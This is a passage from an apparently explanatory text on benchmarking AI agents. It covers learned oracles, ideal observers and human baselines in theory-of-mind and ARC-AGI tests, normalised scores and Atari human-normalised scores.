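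Between the floor and the oracle are learned agents that have to work out the table for themselves. An agent estimates whether agent $j$ knows piece $i$ at time $t$ as

$$K^{(t)}_{ij} = \bigl(F_{ij} \lor S_{ij} \lor K^{(t-1)}_{ij}\bigr) \land \lnot\bigl(B_j \land E_j\bigr)$$

That is, $j$ knows the piece if it started with it ($F$), has just heard it ($S$) or knew it on the previous turn. The exception is when $j$ is on its special cell ($B$) with a full set ($E$), because it has then just forgotten what it learned from others. The agent can't hear distant conversations, so it has to guess part of $S$. One version assumes that agents out of earshot tell each other nothing, another assumes that they say whatever is most useful to their listeners, and a third learns to estimate the probabilities. Another agent has an ordinary learned memory instead of this table.

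Five of the twelve settings show how much the comparison varies. The figures are average rewards per agent.

| Agents | Width | Pieces | Floor, no memory | Memory only | Best agent with an estimated table | Learned oracle | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 40 | 39 | 41 | 42 | 39 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 33 | 24 | 61 | 40 | 58 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 20 | 14 | 41 | 71 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 34 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 60 |
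| 4 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 33 | 99 |

The oracle beat the floor by an average of 127 per cent across the twelve settings. With three agents and nine pieces on the larger grid, it earned almost four times as much as the floor. In the smallest setting it was only 5 per cent ahead, so that setting is of little use for measuring theory of mind.

However, the oracle did not earn the highest possible reward. In the largest setting, the heuristic earned 99, the oracle 33 and the best learned agent without the oracle's information 16. Treating the oracle's score as the maximum would suggest that this learned agent got nearly half of the available reward, when it got less than a sixth of what the heuristic earned. Whenever there were more pieces than agents, the heuristic beat the oracle, by 92 per cent on average. Sclar and colleagues conclude that the training method has difficulty finding a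 good policy even with perfect information. The heuristic may not be the best possible policy either. Its agents help one another by meeting in the same place, so it might earn less with partners that did not follow it.

With three agents and six pieces on the larger grid, an agent that had to estimate the table earned 61 against the oracle's 40. A *normalised score* rescales results so that the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 1. With a floor of 33, this agent's normalised score is

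$$\frac{61 - 33}{40 - 33} = 4$$

It can't have gone four times as far as the best possible player. The figure is also unstable, because the oracle led the floor by only 7 points, with standard deviations of 12 for the oracle and 16 for the floor. With nine training runs of each, a gap of that size could easily be due to luck.

The gap between the oracle and the floor also reflects memory as well as theory of mind. The oracle's table covers the agent's own pieces as well as everyone else's, while the floor agent can't remember which pieces it has learned. An agent could therefore gain a great deal from the table without using any entries about other agents. The memory-only agent helps to separate the two effects. On the published averages, it earned about 17 per cent more than the floor, while the best agent with an estimated table earned 42 per cent more than the memory-only agent. But the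 42 per cent figure uses the best of three versions in each setting, and the estimated table is also a tidier record of the agent's own knowledge than an ordinary learned memory. A cleaner comparison would give one oracle only the entries about itself and another the entire table.

Sclar and colleagues also tested the trained agents in a few arranged scenes. In one test of zeroth-order reasoning on the smaller grid, the agent should approach one of two stationary agents if it remembers having heard a certain piece, and the other if it doesn't. The oracle had this fact in its table, yet it was never right. It always went to the agent that would earn it some reward but was not the best choice. One version that had to estimate the table was right in 23 per cent of trials, and about half of that came from one of its nine training runs, which solved the test perfectly. The scene differed from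 training, where other agents move, and a stationary agent could look like one with nothing to gain from talking.

Another scene shows the difference between full information and ideal inference. The tested agent must give a neighbour a piece the neighbour lacks, without having heard which of two pieces the neighbour has just received. The ideal observer says one piece and then, if necessary, the other, which takes 1.5 turns on average. A perfect player with the oracle's table would need only one turn. The trained oracle succeeded in 71 per cent of trials and took just over three turns in those, 2.1 times the ideal observer's average, so it evidently had trouble using the information.

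### Comparing ideal observers with people

Researchers also use ideal observers as models of how people reason. They compare the model's answers with people's answers across many scenes, then remove parts of the model to see which ones it needs. Baker and colleagues did this with the student who walks among food trucks. For a single action $A$, their full model infers the student's beliefs before and after looking ($B_0$ and $B_1$), his desires $D$, what he perceives $P$, and the situation $S$:

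$$P(B_0, B_1, D, P, S \mid A) \propto P(A \mid B_1, D)\; P(B_1 \mid P, B_0)\; P(P \mid S)\; P(B_0, D, S)$$

From right to left, the factors are the prior, what he would see from where he stands, how he would update his beliefs in response, and what he would then do to get what he wants. Of the reduced models, TrueBelief assumes that he already knows where every truck is, and NoCost assumes that walking takes him no effort.

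In a second experiment, participants saw the path of someone searching for his favourite food cart and had to infer which cart was where. The table gives the correlation of each model, and of the motion heuristic, with people's judgements.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
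| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The reduced models could not predict people's judgements about beliefs at all. The motion heuristic matched the full model on those judgements but fell well behind on the hidden carts, even though the experimenters had fitted 48 separate weights for it. Its uncertainty interval on that task was 0.10 to 0.83, compared with 0.86 to 0.94 for the full model.

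Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, applied the same method to human behavior. Their participants searched a maze for a treasure chest. To pass a barrier, they needed an amulet from one of several wizards, but did not know which wizard had it. Another player knew, and was also looking for a chest, though not necessarily the same one. On each step, participants could pay a little to watch this player move or pay more to move themselves.

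The full model watches only as long as it expects watching to be worth the cost. For each hypothesis $i$ about the other player's goal and beliefs, with probability $p_i$, it works out how many steps $T_i$ it would have to watch and what its own search would cost afterwards, $C_i$. With a cost of $c$ for each step of watching, the expected cost is

$$Q = \sum_i p_i\,(c\,T_i + C_i)$$

Suppose the model would lose 40 points by searching alone and loses one point for each step it spends watching. There is an even chance that the other player will lead it to the right wizard within five steps, which would reduce the loss from searching to 25 points. Otherwise, three steps will show that the other player is going elsewhere, and the loss from searching will still be 40. Then $Q$ is 0.5 × (5 + 25) + 0.5 × (3 + 40), or 36.5. This is less than 40, so the model watches.

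The number of steps the full model spent watching correlated at 0.83 with the number people spent, across 54 versions of the game. The other models fitted poorly. One weighed costs but assumed that the other player always had the same goal, one inferred goals but did not weigh costs, and one only watched. In one maze, people watched for 2.9 steps on average, and for 7.0 when the experimenters added two more wizards. The full model did much the same. The average total cost of a game was less informative, at 77.4 points for people, 76.7 for the full model and 83.7 for the model that weighed costs without inferring goals, with standard errors of more than four points each.

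A correlation doesn't show whether a model gets the amounts right. If a model always predicted exactly twice as much watching as people did, the correlation would be a perfect 1. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, therefore added the *concordance coefficient*, which also falls when two sets of numbers differ in average or spread:

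$$\rho_c = \frac{2\rho\,\sigma_x \sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the averages and standard deviations. If people watched for four steps on average with a standard deviation of two, the model that always doubled their figures would have a concordance of only 0.44. Across four new experiments, the full model had correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 with people and an overall concordance of 0.89, while none of the reduced models exceeded 0.21. Ying and colleagues had set all the model's parameters in advance, so the fit was not a result of tuning.

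People still watched more than the model did, perhaps because they were curious or wanted to be surer before acting. The model also only approximates best play. When it estimates the effort of searching alone, it adds up visits to every remaining wizard, although a player can stop on finding the amulet. Correcting only this overestimate would make watching look less worthwhile and widen the gap between the model and people.

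### The same answers by different processes

These results don't show that people carry out the model's calculations. Baker and colleagues describe their model as a theory of what people compute and make no claim about the steps. Their program considers every combination of beliefs and desires at once, but people could get similar answers by guessing what the student wants, then working out what he must have believed, and going back and forth between the two.

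Two reasoners can be equally close to the ideal but depart from it in different ways, which an evaluator who compares only their distance from the ideal will miss. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated with two language models an experiment that other researchers had run on people, about the probability that a man or a woman is a doctor or a nurse. The people and both language models came close to the answers that Bayes' rule gives, but the order of the questions affected their answers differently. In the language models, but not in people, the effect of order depended consistently on whether the question was about the man or the woman. The language models also stuck rigidly to the claim that nurses do not perform surgery.

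Averages can hide differences among people too. In *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), participants classified simple samples, and Bayes' rule was the best single model of their choices overall. Yet a significant share of participants chose poorly because they gave too much weight either to the sample or to what they knew beforehand. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so a group may look more like an ideal observer than many of its members do.

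Evaluators can learn more about an agent's reasoning process if they look, as they do with diagnostic trials, for cases where different processes should lead to different mistakes. If they have a working solution made of separate parts, they can also experiment on the parts.

### Replacing parts of a working solution

A hand-built solution that plays perfectly can help locate a failure. The evaluator replaces one part with a learned one and leaves the rest unchanged, so any drop in the score must come from the learned part or from how it works with the others. Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda did this in *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, using *Standoff*, the computer version of competitive feeding with five boxes.

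The solution has two parallel chains. One computes what the player sees, what it believes about the treats and which box it should choose. The other does the same for the opponent and passes the opponent's predicted choice to the player. The complete solution chose the right box on every trial, so these parts are enough to solve the task.

They first replaced individual parts with random outputs to check that the solution needed each one. When the final decision was random, accuracy fell to chance, 20 per cent. When the part that tracks when something blocks the opponent's view was random, the player was still perfect when alone, but did worst on the hardest trials, which include all the false-belief trials.

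Then they replaced parts with small neural networks. Each network learned only from whether the player's final choice was right, not from what its own output should have been. After training on the easier trials, a network that tracked where the player saw treats also worked well on the hardest ones. With the network that tracked the opponent's view, the player was right on only 40 to 52 per cent of the hardest trials. After training on every type of trial, nearly all the networks reached over 98 per cent, so in most cases the difficulty was applying what they had learned to new situations.

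As a remedy, Michelson and colleagues had the player use the same network for itself and for the opponent, as if putting itself in the opponent's place, but this did not consistently help. One reason may be that the player's view is never blocked, so it cannot learn from its own experience how a blocked view affects beliefs. Hiding parts of the scene from the player during training did not reliably solve the problem either.

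The results depend on how the researchers divided up the task. A network trained as a whole may have no part that corresponds to "the opponent's view", and its errors may begin somewhere the hand-built solution doesn't represent. A learned part can also stop doing its intended job, since it can produce any output that leads to the right final choice. Language models have no labelled parts to replace, but evaluators can try something similar from outside by giving a model the correct beliefs or, as one condition of MindGames does, revealing the partner's mind to it.

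## Measuring people on the same task

An ideal observer's score shows the best performance the evidence allows, but not whether the instructions make sense or the answer key is right. Evaluators have to give the task to people to find that out. If people answer correctly, the task is solvable and its instructions are clear enough.

A human reference also helps interpret an agent's score, since 85 is well above the human average if people average 60 but well below it if they average 99. Neither use makes human performance the upper limit, because people make mistakes too.

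The ARC Prize Foundation, which develops the ARC-AGI tests, tries out its puzzle games on people during development. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ten members of the public attempted each candidate game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. When too few people finished, staff looked for the level where they gave up and watched recordings of their play to see whether a rule was unclear or the difficulty rose too suddenly. The developer then revised the game.

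Many test designers skip this step. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, took 30 items from each of nine existing tests, two of them on theory of mind, and gave them to 117 people online. On average, people agreed with an item's single official answer 69.7 per cent of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they agreed only 45 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. The participants rated each answer on a slider instead of choosing one, which may have lowered agreement a little. Still, a model that matched every official answer on such a test would respond differently from most people, and it is far from clear that the people would be wrong.

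### Who takes part, and on what terms

The first ARC-AGI test, from 2019, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The player sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) cites a study in which the average worker on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, solved 77 per cent of a public set. The public puzzles are generally easier, so the gap probably comes from differences in the people and their circumstances. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88 per cent on a third set of puzzles, which is higher than the average online worker's score and lower than both testers' scores.

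Because studies by different teams vary in participants, motivation, time limits and screen layout, the foundation ran its own study for the second test, ARC-AGI-2. It recruited 407 people, who worked alone at computers in a conference room after a short tutorial on the controls. It paid them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relation between participants' results and their occupation or their experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles. The exact mix of participants is therefore less of a concern, although people who volunteer for a puzzle session may still differ from those who don't.

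Pay can change how people play. The foundation used similar terms for ARC-AGI-3, paying five dollars for each game finished, and a few participants rushed, dropping hard games to look for easy ones. The foundation excluded their sessions because they seemed to have misunderstood the incentive, though they may have understood it and been trying to earn more. Such exclusions usually raise the human reference, so readers need to know the exclusion rule and whether the evaluator fixed it beforehand.

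Time limits matter less if people stop before reaching them. In ARC-AGI-3 testing, staff prompted participants to finish after 20 minutes and cut them off at 30, but the median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes. People therefore gave up early in at least half of the failed attempts, and a longer limit would not have helped them. They might have persisted with a different incentive.

People also tire, and they bring knowledge that an algorithm lacks. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* uses the example of spotting pedestrians. Unlike a program, a driver eventually gets worse at the task with repetition, and can't set aside what they know about how pedestrians behave. In the illustrative box game, someone who tracks beliefs carefully for 50 trials may stop doing so in the next 50. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the two halves of the session.

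People and agents may also differ in how much they have practised. If an agent has trained on thousands of box-game trials and people see the game for the first time, the comparison mixes reasoning with experience. The evaluator can let people practise until they stop improving, or test an agent that has never seen the game. ARC-AGI-3 takes the second approach. Its participants meet each game without instructions, and its official leaderboard is meant to exclude systems specially prepared for the benchmark.

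### Several numbers that all mean "human level"

Suppose ten people play all 100 trials of the box game. Four track the opponent's beliefs and score 96. Each of them gets four trials wrong, and no two miss the same trial. Another four follow the belief-blind rule that scores 90. The last two believe they move first, always take the large treat, and score 40.

| What the evaluator reports | Score |
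|---|---|
| Average of all ten people | 82.4 |
| Average without the two who misunderstood | 93 |
| Median person | 90 |
| Majority vote on each trial | 90 |
| Best person | 96 |
| Trials that at least two people got right | 100 |

An agent that follows the 90-point rule scores higher than the first of these human figures, the same as the median and the majority vote, and lower than the others. The majority vote fails on the "swapped back" trials, where the four people who track beliefs are outnumbered, so pooling answers doesn't always recover the best reasoning in the group.

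The average is also imprecise. These people give 1,000 answers between them, but an evaluator who wants to know how people in general would score has a sample of ten. With a standard deviation of $s$ = 22.5 points between people, the standard error of the average is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{22.5}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 7.1$$

A 95 per cent confidence interval would extend roughly 16 points on either side. More trials would hardly narrow it, but testing 100 people would reduce the standard error to about two points.

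ARC-AGI-2 has the same ambiguity. People were right in 62 per cent of all 13,405 attempts at test grids, including grids from tasks that the foundation later dropped. Chollet and colleagues describe how the final tasks were selected, then report a success rate of 66 per cent for test grids and 75 per cent when aggregated by task. At least two people solved each task, so the group as a whole scored 100 per cent. A system that scored 80 per cent would be well above the success rate for individual attempts but well below the group's combined score.

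The 100 per cent figure results from how the foundation chose the tasks. It removed any that fewer than two people had solved, so no single person needs to be able to solve them all. If ten people each had only a 30 per cent chance of solving each task, about 85 per cent of the tasks would still be solved by at least two of them. The figure shows that ordinary people can do each task, which is the first use of a human reference, but it is a poor estimate of how well an individual does.

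ARC-AGI-3 builds the human reference into the score itself. For a level on which the agent takes $a$ actions and the human baseline is $h$, the score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. To find $h$, the foundation ranks the people who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the middle count, or the higher of the middle two if the number of people is even.

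People who never completed the level don't affect $h$. A game qualifies if two out of ten people finish it, so the baseline for its last level can be set by the slower of those two, though many games had six or more finishers. A score of 100 per cent therefore describes an imaginary player who finishes every level at the pace of a middling finisher. That player would probably outperform most of the 486 people who took part.

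### The machine's conditions

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a set of ARC-AGI-3 games kept off the public web. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the program that passes each screen of the game to the model and sends the model's reply back.

With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations to fit Astra's memory. The two best scores came from different reasoning settings, but this can't explain the gap, because with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 35.2 per cent on the Standard harness and 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness.

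OpenAI had already complained about the effect. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past that game's first level. OpenAI benefits from the higher figures, but the foundation's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

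Which harness is fairer depends on the comparison. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies because it gives them all the same interface. It is less clear which harness is fairer for comparing Astra with people. People remember what they were thinking on the previous move, and the Provider Adapter gives Astra something similar. But the human participants had no scratch pad, while Astra had one even with the Standard harness. Neither harness reproduces a person's situation, which is a reason to publish both scores.

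Readers can easily overlook which harness produced a score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

A harness can also contain human reasoning. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The researchers' own reasoning may account for much of the first result. This is less of a concern with the Provider Adapter, because it preserves the model's own work and adds no strategy for the games.

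With the Provider Adapter and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The human baseline therefore can't be treated as the best possible play.

### What to report

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological abilities. They drew it up in consultation with 23 experts and suggest that much of it applies to other subjects. When a developer compares a model with people, STREAM calls for four things:

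- who the people were and how the developer recruited them;
- statistics of their performance;
- any differences between their test and the model's;
- how the developer elicited their performance, which would include the pay, time and training already discussed.

A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer another comparison. Both requirements cover only reporting, so a developer could meet them with a badly designed baseline if it described the design honestly.

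McCaslin and colleagues, citing K. Wei and colleagues (2025), write that developers often claim a model scores "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. The phrase could refer to average members of the public or to average virologists.

### Old human scores beside new models

A 2026 re-run of FANToM, the dataset of conversations discussed earlier, is an example of a comparison that uses human scores from someone else's study. The original researchers tested graduate students in 2023. For the re-run, a forum poster gave newer models 174 of the 870 sets of questions, chosen to keep the original mix of lengths and difficulty, and compared the models' results with the students' scores.

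The strictest measure counts a set only if the model answers every theory-of-mind question in it correctly. On this measure, the students scored 87.5 and GPT-4, the best model in 2023, scored 12.3. GPT-5.5 later scored 67.4, and Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60.

The post also replaced the original grading, which matched strings of text and measured similarity, with a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano. Some of the rise since 2023 may therefore come from more lenient grading, which was not applied to the students' answers. The smaller sample adds an uncertainty of about seven points either way to GPT-5.5's score. That is too little to explain a 20-point gap, but nobody retested the students on the same sample.

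The strict measure also magnifies small differences. If each set had five questions and errors were independent, a model that got 92 per cent of individual questions right would get 66 per cent of the sets entirely right, and a person who got 97.4 per cent of questions right would get 88 per cent of the sets. The gap would grow from about five points to more than 20.

Some of the remaining errors are debatable. In one conversation, Collin explains a family tradition to Elena, who leaves. Nina arrives later, and Collin greets her as Elena. The official answer is that Collin thinks Nina doesn't know the tradition, since she wasn't there. One model answered that he thinks she does know it, because he has apparently mistaken her for Elena. This answer was marked wrong, even though it is sound reasoning about a false belief.

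Models also did worse when they had to list everyone who knew a fact than when they had to choose between two statements of one person's belief. They tended to leave people out unless the conversation explicitly confirmed that they knew. This could happen because a model failed to track who was present, or because it applied a stricter standard of proof than the question's author did. Higher scores are ambiguous too, since the shortcut audit described earlier found a simple rule that answers many of FANToM's questions. The re-run is evidence that newer models give many more of the expected answers and probably still trail careful students, but it is much weaker evidence about how well they track beliefs.

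### Performance and competence

The trouble with the FANToM lists illustrates the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced for language. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes competence as the internal knowledge underlying a capacity and performance as the observable behaviour of a system that exercises it. People who know English perfectly well sometimes say "swimmed", and they get lost in sentences with several nested clauses because their working memory runs out.

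In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone applies this to machines. A bored person can fail the box game despite having the ability it tests, and a machine can pass by using a shortcut, without having that ability. So whether their scores differ or match, the scores alone don't settle whether they share an ability. Firestone focuses on differences and describes three ways to find out whether one is superficial.

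Experimenters can give the machine a human limitation. Image-recognition networks sometimes mistake a cat for a dog after changes too small for people to see. These mistakes don't prove that networks recognize images differently from people, because a network receives the exact value of every pixel, while a person looks through an eye. When researchers put a model of the retina in front of several networks, the changes needed to fool them became larger and looked doglike to people too. People who saw the images briefly also answered "dog".

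Experimenters can also put people under the same constraint as the machine. One network confidently labels a pattern of striped noise as a crossword puzzle. No person would volunteer that answer, but the network has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose among a few labels from that list, people agreed with the network more often than expected by chance.

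Sometimes a fair comparison requires testing people and networks on different material. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, and then they suddenly fail. Networks failed just as suddenly when one team chose patches to suit them. In an earlier experiment, which used patches chosen to suit human vision, the networks had seemed to get worse gradually.

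A difference that survives such adjustments is more likely to be real. Firestone's example is judging whether two shapes are the same. People find this trivial, but nine networks scored at or near chance after training, and neither eyesight nor a restricted list of answers could explain that. Even so, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that feedback connections might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks. Other researchers may therefore have gone too far in concluding that networks without such connections, which pass information in only one direction, have a fundamental difficulty with visual relations.

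The distinction can become an excuse, because an advocate can always blame a machine's failure on some constraint and a person's on a bad day. Firestone proposes testing such explanations. When critics suggested that chimpanzees fail to learn English only because of their vocal tracts, researchers tried to teach a chimpanzee sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which weakened the case for a hidden ability.

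*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of what humans can do. Critics of machines do this when they compare an actual machine with an idealised person. The remedy is to measure how people perform on the same task. If a fifth of people also fail a trial, a machine's failure on it is poor evidence that the machine lacks something people have.

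### When the people are infants

Some human baselines have to rely on behavior other than answers. In *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021), Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues wanted to compare machines with infants, who can't follow instructions and have poor control of their hands. Psychologists instead measure how long infants look at an event, because infants tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations.

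In a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward, infants of five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. After the toys were swapped, infants looked longer when the hand reached left again, now for the bear, than when it reached right for the ball. They seem to have expected the hand to reach for the same toy rather than the same place.

The benchmark turns this into short animations of simple shapes on a grid. A machine watches an agent go to one of two objects eight times, then sees two endings. In the expected ending, the agent follows its preferred object to a new place. In the unexpected ending, the agent repeats its old path and arrives at the other object. An observer that reacts only to visual novelty will be more surprised by the expected ending, so the trial distinguishes that rule from an understanding of goals. Other animations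 test whether the observer links a preference to a particular agent, allows for obstacles, recognises that fetching a key is a means to something else, and expects an agent to take the shortest path.

Researchers compare infants and machines by which of two endings each finds more surprising, because infants' looking times don't give a percentage to compare with a machine's score. In 2021 the learned models that Gandhi and colleagues tested did not show the infants' pattern. That pattern, however, came from earlier experiments with hands, puppets and other displays. Gandhi and colleagues designed their animations so that researchers could also show them to infants, but a finding about a hand and a ball need not hold for a square on a grid. The benchmark also covers only goals and preferences, so matching infants on all of it would not show whether a machine can track false beliefs.

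### What an equal score shows

If an agent and a person both score 90 in the box game, they got the same number of trials right. Ying and colleagues call this *human-level* performance and distinguish it from *human-like* performance, which also requires similar errors, similar uncertainty and a similar spread of answers across a population.

Evaluators can measure the similarity of errors with *Cohen's kappa*, a standard measure of agreement. Let $o$ be the share of trials on which the two players are both right or both wrong. If their scores are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share is $e = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, and

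$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}$$

If the agent and a person both score 0.9, $e$ is 0.82. If the agent follows the 90-point rule, it fails on the ten "swapped back" trials. A person who fails on the same ten agrees with the agent on all 100 trials, so $\kappa$ is 1. A person who makes ten careless slips on other trials agrees with the agent on 80, so $\kappa$ is −0.11. This second person has the same score as the agent but evidently reached it in a different way.

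A high kappa is better evidence of similar reasoning than an equal score, but both players may find the same trials hard for different reasons. The person who fails on the "swapped back" trials might be tracking the opponent's beliefs and losing count when the treats move twice. In that case, slowing the swaps or letting the person take notes should improve their score, while the agent that follows the rule will keep making the same ten mistakes.

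## Putting the reference points on one scale

Evaluators often combine an agent's score with its reference scores into one number, especially when they compare tests that count points differently. The usual method is the normalised score, which puts the floor at 0 and the ceiling at 1:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

An agent below the floor gets a negative number, and one above the ceiling gets more than 1.

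### The choice of floor and ceiling

Suppose an agent is right on 88 of the 100 trials in the illustrative box game, and the ceiling is the ideal observer's score of 100. The table gives the agent's normalised score for each of four floors, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Floor | Floor's score | Agent's normalised score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among five boxes | 20 | 0.85 | 0.75 to 0.92 |
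| Random choice between the two baited boxes | 50 | 0.76 | 0.60 to 0.87 |
| "Always small" | 60 | 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.84 |
| The 90-point rule | 90 | −0.20 | −1.00 to 0.36 |

All four numbers describe the same 88 right answers. The 0.85 means that the agent does much better than someone picking boxes blindly, as most people would expect. The −0.20 means that its total is no evidence that it does more than follow a rule that ignores beliefs. An evaluator who wants to test for the intended reasoning should therefore use the strongest belief-blind rule as the floor, because a lower floor raises the score without any change in the answers.

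The last interval is wide because the formula divides by the gap between floor and ceiling. If the trials are independent, the agent's long-run score is probably between 80 and 94 per cent. Dividing that range by a gap of 10 points gives an interval eight times as wide as dividing it by a gap of 80.

The result also depends on the ceiling. Measured from the two-box floor, the same agent gets 1.17 if the ceiling is the average score of the ten imaginary people in the previous section (82.4), and 0.83 if it is their highest score (96).

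### Two agents with the same total

Suppose two agents both score 88. The first is right on 88 of the 90 ordinary trials and none of the ten "swapped back" trials. The second is right on 78 of the ordinary trials and all ten "swapped back" trials. Every normalised score in the table is the same for both agents.

The first agent behaves like the 90-point rule with two errors. A belief tracker that is wrong on 12 per cent of trials would get about 79 ordinary trials and nine "swapped back" trials right, close to the second agent's result. The chance that it would get all ten "swapped back" trials wrong is less than one in a billion.

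The second agent got all ten right, but so does the "always small" rule. The agent's score in the other column shows that it is not following that rule, which gets only 50 of the ordinary trials right. It could still be following the amended rule with an exception for two swaps.

Ten trials are enough to tell these two agents apart. The 95 per cent interval for the long-run success rate on "swapped back" trials is 0 to 31 per cent for the first and 69 to 100 per cent for the second. But most agents' results will be less clear. An agent that gets seven of the ten right has an interval of 35 to 93 per cent, which includes the success rates of both a coin toss and the careless belief tracker. With 70 right out of 100, the interval would shrink to 60 to 79 per cent and exclude both.

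The tie at 88 also depends on how many trials of each type the designer included. If the two types counted equally, the first agent would score 49 and the second 93.

### References in an unexpected order

The order from the informed oracle down to the belief-blind rule holds only for players that make the best use of their information, which real people and trained agents often fail to do.

The ten imaginary people, for example, average less than the 90-point rule. An evaluator who used the rule as the floor and their average as the ceiling would divide by a negative number. The agent that scored 88 would get 0.26, and a perfect agent would get −1.32.

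Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, give a real example from Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Players judging whether messages were lies were correct for 91.4 per cent of them. Trusting every message would have been correct for 94.9 per cent, since few were lies, but it would never have caught a lie, so its higher accuracy doesn't make it the better guide. Beaumaster and Schrater calculate that acting on suspicions is worthwhile if believing one lie does more harm than six false accusations. These figures imply that the players caught roughly one lie in seven.

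People can also beat a learned oracle. Anyone who hit on the simple routine that outscored SymmToM's trained oracle would have done so.

### Human-normalised Atari scores

Researchers who train agents to play Atari games have used normalised scores for over a decade because raw points are not comparable across games. A competent player gets about 12 points in Boxing and about 35,000 in Crazy Climber.

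In 2015 the AI company DeepMind published results for the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned 49 games from the pixels on the screen and the score. On the scale that Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, describe, random play is 0 per cent and a professional games tester is 100 per cent. DQN got more than 75 per cent in over half the games. Its results were very uneven, as the scores in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) show. In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo against the clock, random play scored 65.2, the tester 4,335 and DQN 328.3. DQN's normalised score was therefore

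$$\frac{328.3 - 65.2}{4335 - 65.2} \approx 6.2\%$$

In another game, Name This Game, it was 278 per cent.

The tester soon looked like a weak reference. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) notes that the tester practised each game for about two hours, and DQN for about 924. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, looked up the human world records for 58 games. On the usual scale, the records had a median of 4,400 per cent, compared with 200 per cent for Rainbow, a leading agent of the time. They then set 100 per cent at the world record instead of the tester's score. On this scale their improved agent, Rainbow-IQN, had a median of 3.1 per cent, although it beat the record in four games.

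World records, by contrast, overstate human ability because they are the best of many attempts by many people. Some also took hours of play, while most researchers stopped their agents after 30 minutes. The 2019 figures are also out of date. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a mean of 77 per cent on the records scale for a later agent, LBC. Rainbow-IQN's mean was 31 per cent.

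Replacing the tester with the record changes which agents count as "superhuman", though not which agent is better at any one game. It also changes averages over many games, because the gap between floor and ceiling determines how much each point adds to the normalised score. In Boxing the tester beat random play by only 12 points, so each extra point adds 8.3 percentage points to an agent's normalised score. Researchers still use the tester's 2015 scores as fixed references, which keeps new results comparable with old ones. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) is one example.

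A score of 1 can mean different things on different benchmarks. *VISTA* (2026) takes its human reference for one set of games from a single novice player, and for another from the median of the participants who played each game online.

### Averages that a few games dominate

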